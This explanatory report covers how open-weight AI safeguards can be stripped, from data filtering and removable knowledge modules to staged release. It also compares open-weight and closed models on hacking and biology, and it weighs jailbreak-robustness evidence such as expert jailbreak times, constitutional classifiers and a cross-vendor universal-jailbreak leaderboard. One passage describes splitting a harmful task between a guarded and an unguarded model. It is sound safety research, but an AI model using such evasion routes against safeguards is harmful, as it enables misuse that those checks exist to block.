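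### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can try to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge, so that it doesn't remain in the model when safeguards are removed. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered biology relevant to weapons out of the pretraining data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch.

Their filter first checked every document for terms from a list. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged. In the strictest version, the researchers removed everything flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, they also used a classifier during the final phase of training to restore flagged documents that looked harmless. Running the classifier added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

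The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about biological threats, about as much text as a couple of thousand books. Models with the best safeguards added after pretraining resisted less than a tenth as much fine-tuning.

That is still tiny compared with the 550 billion tokens used in the original training. The commenter who answered Greenblatt in 2024 guessed that someone could restore missing biology knowledge with less than 5% of the original computing power. The attack in this test used about 0.05%, so the models' resistance to it doesn't disprove that guess.

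The results also call for caution because the models were small and weak by current standards. The researchers trained the unfiltered model only until it got half the answers right on a four-option biology test, where guessing would get a quarter. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when a user supplied it in the request. O'Brien and colleagues found that one kind of safeguard added after pretraining helped against this, but none of the defences they tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

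How much this weakness matters depends on the user. Someone who knows which papers to look for can give them to the model, but a beginner may not know what is missing. Casper and colleagues note that experts are better than other people at searching for answers in their own field, and they suspect that the same is true of models. If so, a model that never learned virology would be a worse research assistant even with internet access. As far as they knew, nobody had tested this directly in large models.

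O'Brien and Casper also helped write that review of open problems, so results from other teams are particularly useful. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford remove individual tokens instead of whole documents. In their experiments on models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). That is encouraging, because one might expect a larger model to work out the missing knowledge from the remaining data.

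Filtering has also failed for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, according to a study cited by Casper and colleagues. They suspect that the details of the filtering matter, but developers often don't publish how much data they removed, so outsiders can't easily work out why some attempts succeed and others fail.

Some researchers go further and train against the unwanted knowledge while the model is still learning everything else. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tested this with medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous biology. The researchers filtered medical text out of the main training data and, at intervals during pretraining, adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting such text. Bringing the resulting one-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one took more than 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. The researchers ran this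 test themselves, on a very small model. An increase of this kind would be valuable if it held for leading models, because undoing filtering otherwise takes little computing power.

### Why biology is easier to leave out than hacking

Filtering reduces a model's usefulness least when the dangerous material is in specialized documents that most users' work doesn't depend on, as is the case in much of biology. A model can write contracts, translate novels and debug software without having read papers on how viruses spread. Developers of models trained on biological sequences already filter this way. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* notes that the training data for Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. ESM3-open, a model of proteins, was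 trained without a large set of viral proteins.

Hacking depends much more on skills that developers want their models to have. A good programmer needs to understand how software fails, and that understanding is much of what it takes to find flaws in it. Bengio and colleagues cite coding as a skill that is highly valuable for legitimate work but also useful for attacks. A developer could remove every hacking manual from the training data and still produce a model that is good at hacking, because the data would still include code. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without harming defensive work.

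The ability to use supplied information also matters more in hacking than in biology. Someone attacking a program often has a copy of it and can give it to the model, so the request already contains the most important facts. A beginner in biology would first have to find the right papers and work out which ones to trust.

Casper and colleagues read the evidence so far as showing that leaving a whole area of science out of the training data can produce a durable safeguard, while leaving out a narrow topic may not. In biology, wider filters make the model less useful to people who develop vaccines. Filtering also does little to stop simpler behaviour such as writing offensive text, probably because a model needs so little training to learn it.

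Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, raised a different objection in The Irish Times. A model without information about a danger may fail to detect when someone is using it maliciously. This is a drawback for a model that still has its refusals, but it matters less once someone has removed them, because the model would then help even if it detected the danger.

### Putting dangerous knowledge in a removable part

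Filtering also removes the same knowledge for every user. A developer who wants to serve vaccine researchers as well as the public has to train a second model that includes the missing material, and training five versions for five groups costs about five times as much as training one. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to get the effect of several versions from a single round of training. Most of the team work at AE Studio, a technology company, and two are at Anthropic.

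One method adds small modules to an ordinary model, one for each sensitive subject, and labels the training text by subject. General text trains the shared part of the model. A virology paper always trains the virology module but trains the shared part only some of the time, so most of the specialized knowledge should collect in the module. The developer can then switch the module on for approved researchers and off for everyone else, and can delete it before publishing the weights.

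In the main experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters and gave them modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language. They scored each model on a subject by comparing it with an ordinary model partway through training. A score of 0.6 means that the model predicts text on that subject as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. This doesn't mean the model has learned 60% of the subject, because much of what helps a model predict a virology paper is ordinary English, which it learns early.

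With its modules removed, the model performed about as poorly on the removed subjects as one trained on filtered data, and it kept its general ability. The method did better than filtering when the researchers labelled only half of the training text. The modular model scored 0.60 on the removed subjects and the filtered model scored 0.85, where lower is better. If a virology paper is unlabelled, a filter misses it and the whole model is trained on it. The researchers think that in the modular model, much of the paper's content collects in the module that already specializes in virology, which the developer later removes. This could be a large practical advantage, since no developer can label trillions of tokens perfectly.

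The researchers also checked whether fine-tuning could restore the removed knowledge. The modular model resisted about as well as a filtered one and much better than a model that had gone through unlearning. But they fine-tuned on only about half a million tokens, roughly 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues. They say this simulates a limited attacker, and they expect that one with more data or computing power could recover part of the knowledge.

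The gap between what the models kept and what they lost grew as the team scaled them from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, though the team trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. The team doesn't know whether this trend continues in leading models, or whether the later training that turns a model into a chatbot would mix the subjects together again. The team measured how well the models predicted text, which is only an indirect guide to what someone could do with them.

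The experiment provides little evidence about hacking. The cybersecurity module was trained on research papers, while ordinary code was used to train the shared part of the model. Deleting the module might remove some knowledge of the security literature but leave most of the programming skill an attacker would want. Roland and colleagues warn that no method may be able to separate abilities that overlap heavily.

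Modular training could also make closed models harder to misuse. A jailbreak can get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse, but it can't activate a module that the developer has left out of that user's copy. Rathi and Radford suggest a similar approach with filtering, giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a fully capable one. Either approach would make it less important to block every jailbreak, at least in subjects that a developer can separate from the rest.

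### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, a developer first offers the model to a small group or through its own service, watches how people use it, and publishes the weights later if nothing alarming turns up. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3. Staged release doesn't make the weights any harder to alter, but the developer can use what it learns to improve the safeguards or decide against publishing the weights while it still can.

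A fine-tuning service can be one of the stages. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer using it this way would normally not restrict the training data, in order to see what people would do with the weights if they had them. A developer who means to keep a model closed would want to restrict that data.

Researchers are also looking for options between open and closed release, where people can run some of the model themselves. A developer might publish most of the model's layers and keep the rest on its own servers. Users would need those servers for every answer, so the developer could still cut them off. But the two parts have to exchange data constantly, which slows the model down, and researchers don't yet know how much it would cost to reconstruct the missing layers of a large model. Another option is to publish the model in encrypted form, but existing methods can handle only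 models with tens of millions of parameters, far smaller than any leading model.

How much misuse staged release prevents is hard to measure, because that would require knowing what people would have done after a faster release. Staged release probably works best at revealing accidents and unexpected uses. An attacker who knows that the weights will be public in a month has good reason to wait, but defenders can use that month to prepare, especially if they are among the first to get access.

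Staging is useful only if the developer is willing to stop. A person close to Meta told the Financial Times that the company doesn't release models it judges to pose a catastrophic risk unless it finds sufficient ways to reduce that risk. Tse and colleagues argue that because developers of open-weight models can't rely on later safeguards, they should set lower warning levels than closed developers do. But testing a model as released can't show what it will do after someone alters it. When they wrote, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it after harmful fine-tuning.

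### How much difficulty is enough

Anyone with enough data and computing power can undo any of these safeguards. Casper and colleagues therefore set the goal of making harmful changes "sufficiently onerous", and they are unsure whether even that is achievable. They estimate that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning can take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Computing may not be the main obstacle, though. Teaching a model something it never learned also requires someone to find, judge and prepare suitable training text. People with the expertise to do this might not need the model's help, and beginners, who do need it, may not be able to choose the text. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle this is. Finding out seems more important than making a defence withstand another few thousand training steps.

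However much it costs to strip a model of its safeguards, only one person has to pay. Suppose it costs $5,000 and 1,000 people want a stripped copy. Most of them would give up at that price, but if one pays and uploads the result, the other 999 get it free. A safeguard on an open-weight model therefore has to discourage everyone who is both able to remove it and willing to share the result, while a safeguard on a closed model can succeed by discouraging the average attacker.

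This favours safeguards that remove knowledge over those that protect refusals. Many people who mean no harm dislike refusals and are willing to publish models without them. Far fewer have a reason to collect material on biological weapons, train a model on it and upload the result, and a site such as Hugging Face would have a clearer reason to delete that model. If the original model never learned the material, most of the stripped copies on public sites would answer requests for help with a weapon, but their answers would be of little use.

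To deter an attacker, removing a safeguard also has to be expensive compared with the rest of the attack. A group that can afford a laboratory won't abandon its plans over another $10,000, while someone working alone might. The cost is likely to fall as computing gets cheaper. If removing a safeguard cost $100,000 today and the price halved every year, it would cost $12,500 in three years. Attackers also never have to spend more than it would cost to train an equally good model without the safeguard, or to download one. Filtering of training data by Google or Meta achieves little if another company publishes an equally capable model trained on unfiltered data.

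If developers of open-weight models widely adopted such measures, safeguards on closed models would become more valuable, because an attacker refused by a closed model would lose more by switching to a stripped open-weight model.

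## How far open-weight models trail in dangerous capabilities

An attacker who has to switch to a stripped model loses little if open-weight models are nearly as good as closed ones at the planned attack. Researchers usually measure this gap as a capability lag. They test an open-weight model, find the first closed model that did at least as well, and count the months between the two releases. Recent estimates for hacking mostly fall between four and seven months. Estimates for biology rest on much less evidence.

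### How to measure a lag

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applies this method to an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face used in its investigation, scored 51 in June 2026, about the same as GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. But Fable 5, the best closed model at the time, scored 60. The lag measures how old GLM-5.2's level of ability was, not how far closed models had moved on since.

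Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into its own index. In October 2025 it estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by three months on average. For the period since January 2026, it puts the lag at four months, or 8 points on the index. It compares 8 points to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. A gap that large can correspond to a lag of only four months if closed models improve in jumps. For example, if closed models reach 100 points in January and 110 in April, an open-weight model that reaches 100 in May is four months behind, but it may need much longer than four months to gain the other ten points.

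The lag also grows until a better open-weight model appears. If a new one came out every four months, each four months behind closed models on the day of release, the lag would average six months. Luck can make the lag look longer than it is. *How far behind are open models?* points out that the first model to reach a given score has often had a lucky result. Testers usually run more closed models than open ones, so closed models have more chances of getting one.

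A general index can also mislead about a particular danger. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) explains its own index in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It gives each model an ability score, θ, and each task a difficulty score, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is then:

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. On the published scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, so a model 400 points better would solve the same task about 91% of the time. The formula assumes that a better model's odds of success are higher by the same factor on every task, so it can't represent a model that is excellent at mathematics and mediocre at hacking.

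GLM-5.2 was close to being such a model. In CAISI's tests it scored 97.8% on competition mathematics problems, slightly more than Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic had given to selected partners in April. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can develop an attack from a known flaw in part of the Chrome browser, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview 57.2%. Averaging the two tests would hide much of the gap in exploit development, which is the skill that matters to a hacker.

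### The lag in hacking

In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public estimate of the gap in hacking ability, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* One set of tests had 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from technically minded beginner to expert level. At each level, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

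In the other set, a model had to attack a simulated company network by itself. The main network requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives this result less weight because it has few such networks, and because a model may fail by losing track of a long plan as well as by lacking a hacking skill.

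| Test of GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index from Artificial Analysis | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| CAISI's general tests | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 6 months |
| CAISI's hacking tests | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 4 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | About 4 months |
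| AISI's simulated networks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |

CAISI's general estimate of the lag is two months longer than its hacking tests suggest, so anyone relying on it would have overestimated how long defenders had. The lag had also shortened. Through most of 2025, open-weight models trailed by six to ten months on AISI's hacking tests. AISI warns that its figures apply only to hacking and can't be used to infer the lag in other capabilities.

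Uren claimed that the hacker he described could now do as well with an open-weight model, and these results provide some of the evidence his claim lacked. GLM-5.2, which is not the model Uren named, matched both closed models the hacker had used, Opus 4.5 on AISI's simulated networks and GPT-5.2 on CAISI's general tests. An open-weight model was probably good enough for break-ins of that kind by June 2026.

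Closed models keep a larger lead on the hardest tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released that July. It beat GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, but it didn't achieve the most severe outcome, running any code the attacker chooses, on any of 41 flaws. The best closed models achieved it on an average of 20. On the 32-step network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5.

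Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models succeeded six and seven times. A one-in-ten success rate may be enough for an attacker who can fail without consequences. If attempts were independent, 20 of them would have about an 88% chance of producing at least one success. The simulated network had no defenders, however, and real defenders might notice the failed attempts.

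Open-weight models are also cheap to run repeatedly. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt on the network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.3, in stages because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on a version of Epoch's index limited to hacking. It finds a longer lag than AISI found for GLM-5.2 on short tasks, but the tests differ, so the two estimates don't establish that open-weight models fell further behind over the summer.

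Other tests from late 2026 produced closer results. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which relays a WIRED report, describes two simulated break-ins run by the testing company Vals. A restricted OpenAI model met about 81% of the goals and an open-weight DeepSeek model 73%. In the harder scenario, where the model had to break into one company to reach another, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 goals and DeepSeek's met 21. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's.

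In a test by A Security, an Israeli company, the open-weight models DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 matched or beat all five closed models at finding flaws the company had planted in web applications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The closed models came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, and none came from Anthropic. The test is good evidence that open-weight models can do this common kind of work, but not that they have caught up with the best closed models.

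Those closed models had meanwhile improved again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on a better-protected network, which the institute built without deliberately leaving a way in. With their hacking safeguards off, both Astra models took control of the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had not yet tested other developers' models on this network, so we can't say how far open-weight models trail in this ability.

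### The lag in biology

The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on biology as well as hacking and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in both, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, including biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test with it.

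SaferAI's Henry Papadatos concluded that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". A weaker model that complies with any request can be more dangerous in practice than a stronger one that refuses. This holds for people who ask plainly and give up after a refusal, but the difference in ability still matters for anyone who can jailbreak the stronger model.

CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive questions about biology, and it answered more of them, in more detail, than the American models did. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the results reflect GLM-5.2's safeguards rather than its knowledge. On a separate test of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Mythos Preview 92.9%. Nearly every leading model does this well, so the test doesn't distinguish which would be more useful to someone troubleshooting a failed experiment.

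Open-weight models could trail by more in biology than in hacking if their developers filter dangerous material out of the training data, or by less if published knowledge is most of what an attacker needs. But the lag in months may be the wrong measure if the main danger is beginners making known weapons, since an open-weight model could be a year behind the best closed model and still be good enough to help them.

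### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI took a more direct approach, described in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*. Its researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a skilled attacker might. For biology, they gathered tasks related to creating biological threats, let the model browse the web, and rewarded it for doing the tasks well. For hacking, they trained it on security competition problems in an environment where it could write and run code.

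The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, the altered gpt-oss might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it didn't substantially advance the state of the art. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

This method suits open-weight models because it measures the capabilities an attacker could get from the weights, including ones the released model lacked. The comparison with o3 tested whether the altered model was dangerous by OpenAI's own standard, and the comparison with other open-weight models tested how much risk its release would add. The main weakness is that a company's researchers can only estimate the worst case, because someone with better data or methods might get more out of the same weights years later. OpenAI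 was also judging a product it wanted to release.

The conclusion about gpt-oss may still be right, but the best open-weight models were soon no longer "below o3". On Epoch AI's general index, the larger version of gpt-oss scores 140.8 and o3 scores 147.3. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026, and Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April. The margins of error overlap, and the index doesn't show whether the Kimi models are more dangerous in biology. The evidence is more direct for hacking, where GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which came out almost ten months after o3.

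Later releases have also raised the baseline for marginal risk, so a developer could now publish a model much more capable than gpt-oss and still find that it added little risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The comparison with a fixed danger level would still show the increase in capability.

The 2026 government tests didn't repeat OpenAI's method. CAISI left GLM-5.2's refusals in place. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. A well-resourced group that trained GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 for an attack might therefore do better than the published lags imply.

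### How closed models' abilities spread

Developers of open-weight models can use distillation to avoid rediscovering everything that closed developers know. They send a closed model many requests, collect its answers, and train their own model to give similar ones. For example, a supermarket could train a cooking assistant on thousands of recipes from a rival's assistant without seeing that assistant's weights.

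According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai might have distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 without permission. Z.ai didn't respond to Axios, and the claim remains unproven. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 less than eight weeks before GLM-5.2 came out, so any answers copied from it probably shaped only the last stage of training.

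Jailbreak robustness does little to prevent rivals from distilling a closed model's general ability, because most of the useful answers are about ordinary programming, mathematics and science, which the model is supposed to give. Safeguards may still keep the most dangerous skills out of the distilled model, because a rival will collect few examples of finished attacks if classifiers block requests for them.

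Distillation could explain why Kimi K3 came close to the best American models overall but did poorly at the hardest hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* also raises this possibility. But a shortage of computing power or of training data on hacking could produce the same pattern.

Someone who stole a closed model's weights could remove its safeguards, as with any open-weight model, and would have its capabilities without waiting for open-weight models to catch up. The developer's defence against theft is computer security. Jailbreak robustness might help indirectly, by stopping a thief from using a strong closed model to break in. The Astra models took over a test network that imitated a company doing sensitive commercial research, where the goal was to control the research systems. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber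 range* (2026), a typical successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

The page also lists reasons for caution. The simulated company had no security staff to respond, and a mistake in its setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. A leading AI company should be much harder to steal from, but an attacker who could jailbreak Astra would have a better chance than one limited to an open-weight model.

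An attacker can also combine a strong model that has safeguards with a weaker one that doesn't. Suppose the supermarket's assistant is an excellent cook but won't discuss wine, while a stripped model will discuss wine but knows little about food. A customer can ask the assistant which flavours would suit a complicated stew, then ask the stripped model for a wine with those flavours. The assistant does the difficult part without being asked about wine.

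Someone planning an attack could divide the work in the same way, giving the closed model only parts that look innocent. This requires no jailbreak, so making jailbreaks harder doesn't prevent it. Monitoring might catch a suspicious series of requests, but the developer would never see the openly harmful ones. In the earlier calculation, this would raise the chance of success without a jailbreak. If that chance rose from 4% to 6%, the same improvement in safeguards would prevent 2.4 attacks per 100 attempts instead of 3.6.

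Combining closed and open-weight models has limits. The attacker has to divide the project and put the answers together, which a beginner may not be able to do. The hardest part may also be recognizably harmful by itself, such as turning a browser flaw into a working attack, and then the attacker still needs a jailbreak or a better open-weight model.

Even defensive work with closed models can help attackers. A strong model finds a flaw, the software company publishes the corrected code, and an attacker studies the correction to learn where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. An open-weight model can therefore exploit some flaws that it might not have found. Mozilla can reduce this danger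 by getting fixes to users faster, which safeguards on closed models can't do.

### What could lengthen or shorten the lag

Leading closed developers can spend more on computing power, but matching an older model takes much less of it than building the first of its kind. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a tenth of the computing power OpenAI used for GPT-5, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. The two models came out less than six months apart and scored within two points of each other on Epoch's index.

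Tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, where Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek are based, would slow these companies down. The limits would probably do more to keep them from matching the newest closed models than from matching last year's. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Because the gap varies so much, it would be hard to tell how much of any change was due to chip controls.

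Closed developers could also make distillation harder by limiting how many requests an account can send, looking for groups of accounts that seem to be collecting training data, and hiding a model's reasoning steps. How much this would lengthen the lag depends on how much open-weight developers rely on distillation, which outsiders can't easily measure. Request limits also inconvenience legitimate customers who send many requests.

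The lag also depends on business decisions. Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models, offered Muse Spark only as a service in April 2026. Muse Spark scores 155.1 on Epoch's index, while Kimi K2.6, the strongest open-weight model on the index that month, scores 151.6. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights, the lag would have shortened immediately. If Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek all stopped publishing their weights, the lag would start to grow without any change in the technology.

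Closed developers may already be further ahead than the public figures suggest. Tech Jack Solutions, summarizing Epoch's analysis, notes that the real lag may exceed four months because companies keep some advanced models unpublished. Withholding a model makes it much harder for rivals to distil and for attackers to jailbreak. (Anthropic's public Fable models are different, because only safeguards separate them from the restricted Mythos models.)

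If companies withheld more of their best models from the public, the lag between closed and open-weight models could grow, but jailbreak resistance could matter less. Most attackers would have access only to the weaker closed models still on sale, and jailbreaking one might give them little more than they could already get from an open-weight model stripped of its safeguards.

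## How much harder closed models have become to jailbreak

When a closed model is more capable than open-weight models at dangerous tasks, its safeguards keep that extra capability from attackers only if the model is hard to jailbreak. The best-defended closed models have become much harder to jailbreak since 2024, particularly for requests for help with biological weapons. Other leading closed models are still easy to jailbreak.

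### Ways to measure robustness

The simplest test sends a model a fixed set of jailbreaks and counts how often it gives harmful help. OpenAI's refusal rate for Astra comes from such a test. A developer can easily repeat the test on every new model, so it is useful for noticing when a safeguard has become worse.

But testing a new defence against a fixed set of jailbreaks usually makes it look stronger than it is, because the people who wrote the jailbreaks had never studied that defence. Developers also patch jailbreaks that circulate widely, and a patch that stops one version may not stop a slightly different one. So *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study for FAR.AI, adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them exactly.

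An average success rate can also hide the result that matters most to an attacker. A model that resists 990 of 1,000 jailbreaks scores 99%, but an attacker needs only one of the other ten if it works on nearly every question about biological weapons.

Testers can instead time how long experts take to find a universal jailbreak. The experts study the defence and change their approach when something fails, as a real attacker would, so their hours are closer to the time a real attacker would need. A beginner would need much longer, and someone given a working jailbreak would need almost no time. To turn expert hours into j, the chance of a successful jailbreak in the earlier calculation, we would also need to know how long attackers keep trying and whether the developer bans them before they succeed.

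A bounty programme pays outsiders who find a jailbreak. If nobody claims the reward, we learn only that the participants didn't find one in the time they spent, and people who could sell a jailbreak for more elsewhere have little reason to take part. Anthropic runs a programme for security researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on all these measures, so testers also need to know how often safeguards block harmless requests. That rate depends on whose requests they count. If one request in 1,000 concerns biology and a classifier wrongly blocks half of those, it blocks 0.05% of all requests. Most customers would never notice, but biologists would find the model nearly useless for their work.

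### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a defence that Anthropic built against universal jailbreaks. The researchers write a set of rules, called a constitution, that defines which content is harmful and which is acceptable. They use the rules to generate artificial examples of both, then train two classifiers on the examples, one for requests and one for answers. The answer classifier checks the text as the model writes it, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through. When a new threat appears, the researchers can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting to collect real ones.

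People spent thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak of the 2025 system. Anthropic began using this kind of classifier on its public products in May 2025, when it released Opus 4.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes an improved system whose classifiers read each answer together with the conversation that led to it. The older system checked each answer in isolation, which left it weak against answers like "about 200 grams" that mean little without the question.

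Running a large classifier on every conversation would be expensive, so a small one screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to the large one. For example, if the small classifier costs one cent per 1,000 exchanges, the large one costs a dollar, and the small one passes on 2% of exchanges, the average cost per 1,000 falls from a dollar to three cents. The system also uses probes, which are simple calculations on the model's internal activity. Probes require little extra computation because the model produces that activity anyway.

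Together, these changes cut the computing needed to a fortieth of what the researchers' basic version of the new classifier used. That basic version was more of a starting point than a product, so the figure doesn't mean that safeguards need 40 times less computing than they did in 2025. Still, the computing needed is now a weak reason for a developer to leave its models without classifiers.

In more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the new system, nobody found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give. This is good evidence that there is no easy universal jailbreak, but the standard for a successful attack is high. Someone who got full answers to five of the eight questions would count as having failed, though five might be enough for some projects. The system refused only 0.05% of requests from real customers, but as the biology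 example shows, the refusal rate in one profession could still be high.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

Outside experts have had more success against closed models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes tests in which the institute's staff worked with leading AI companies and posed as attackers. They tested two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply an already public jailbreak to the older system. The newer system took an expert more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

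The newer system took about 40 times more effort to jailbreak, but the two jailbreaks worked about equally well once the experts had them. The institute doesn't name the systems, so some of the difference may be between two companies' safeguards rather than one company's progress.

The institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. The answers it obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those from a similarly capable model without safeguards, so a successful attacker loses little of the model's ability.

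Progress outside biology was much smaller. Davies, a member of the institute, says in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that a jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. The institute gives two reasons for such differences: developers build some classifiers for a single subject, which leaves others exposed, and a subject with few innocent uses is easier to guard without obstructing ordinary customers. In some cases the model answered the testers without a jailbreak.

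The institute found little sign that more capable models are better at resisting attacks. It compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Differences in scores accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance. The institute thinks robustness depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into building and testing its defences.

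By 2026, at least one leading model also took experts hours to jailbreak for hacking. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had identified for the test, including multi-step tasks that the model carried out as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also says Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

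The number of hours experts need to find a jailbreak will overstate the effort required if attackers can automate the search. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker would still have to build or obtain something similar. If the search involved many suspicious requests, the developer would also have many chances to notice and ban the account.

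### The same attacks on four companies' models

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues ran the same jailbreaks against closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. A program chose 1,000 combinations of these techniques at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500.

The harmful requests covered five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on a few requests and dropped any combination that failed on more than half of them. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it eventually succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one area.

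| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the tester's combinations were universal jailbreaks, even though the tester hadn't tailored them to any particular model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 for hacking alone at $24.

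These costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating the real cost of an attack. The $14,000 figure is a lower bound. Even if three in every 1,000 random combinations worked, a search of 1,000 would find no working combination about 5% of the time.

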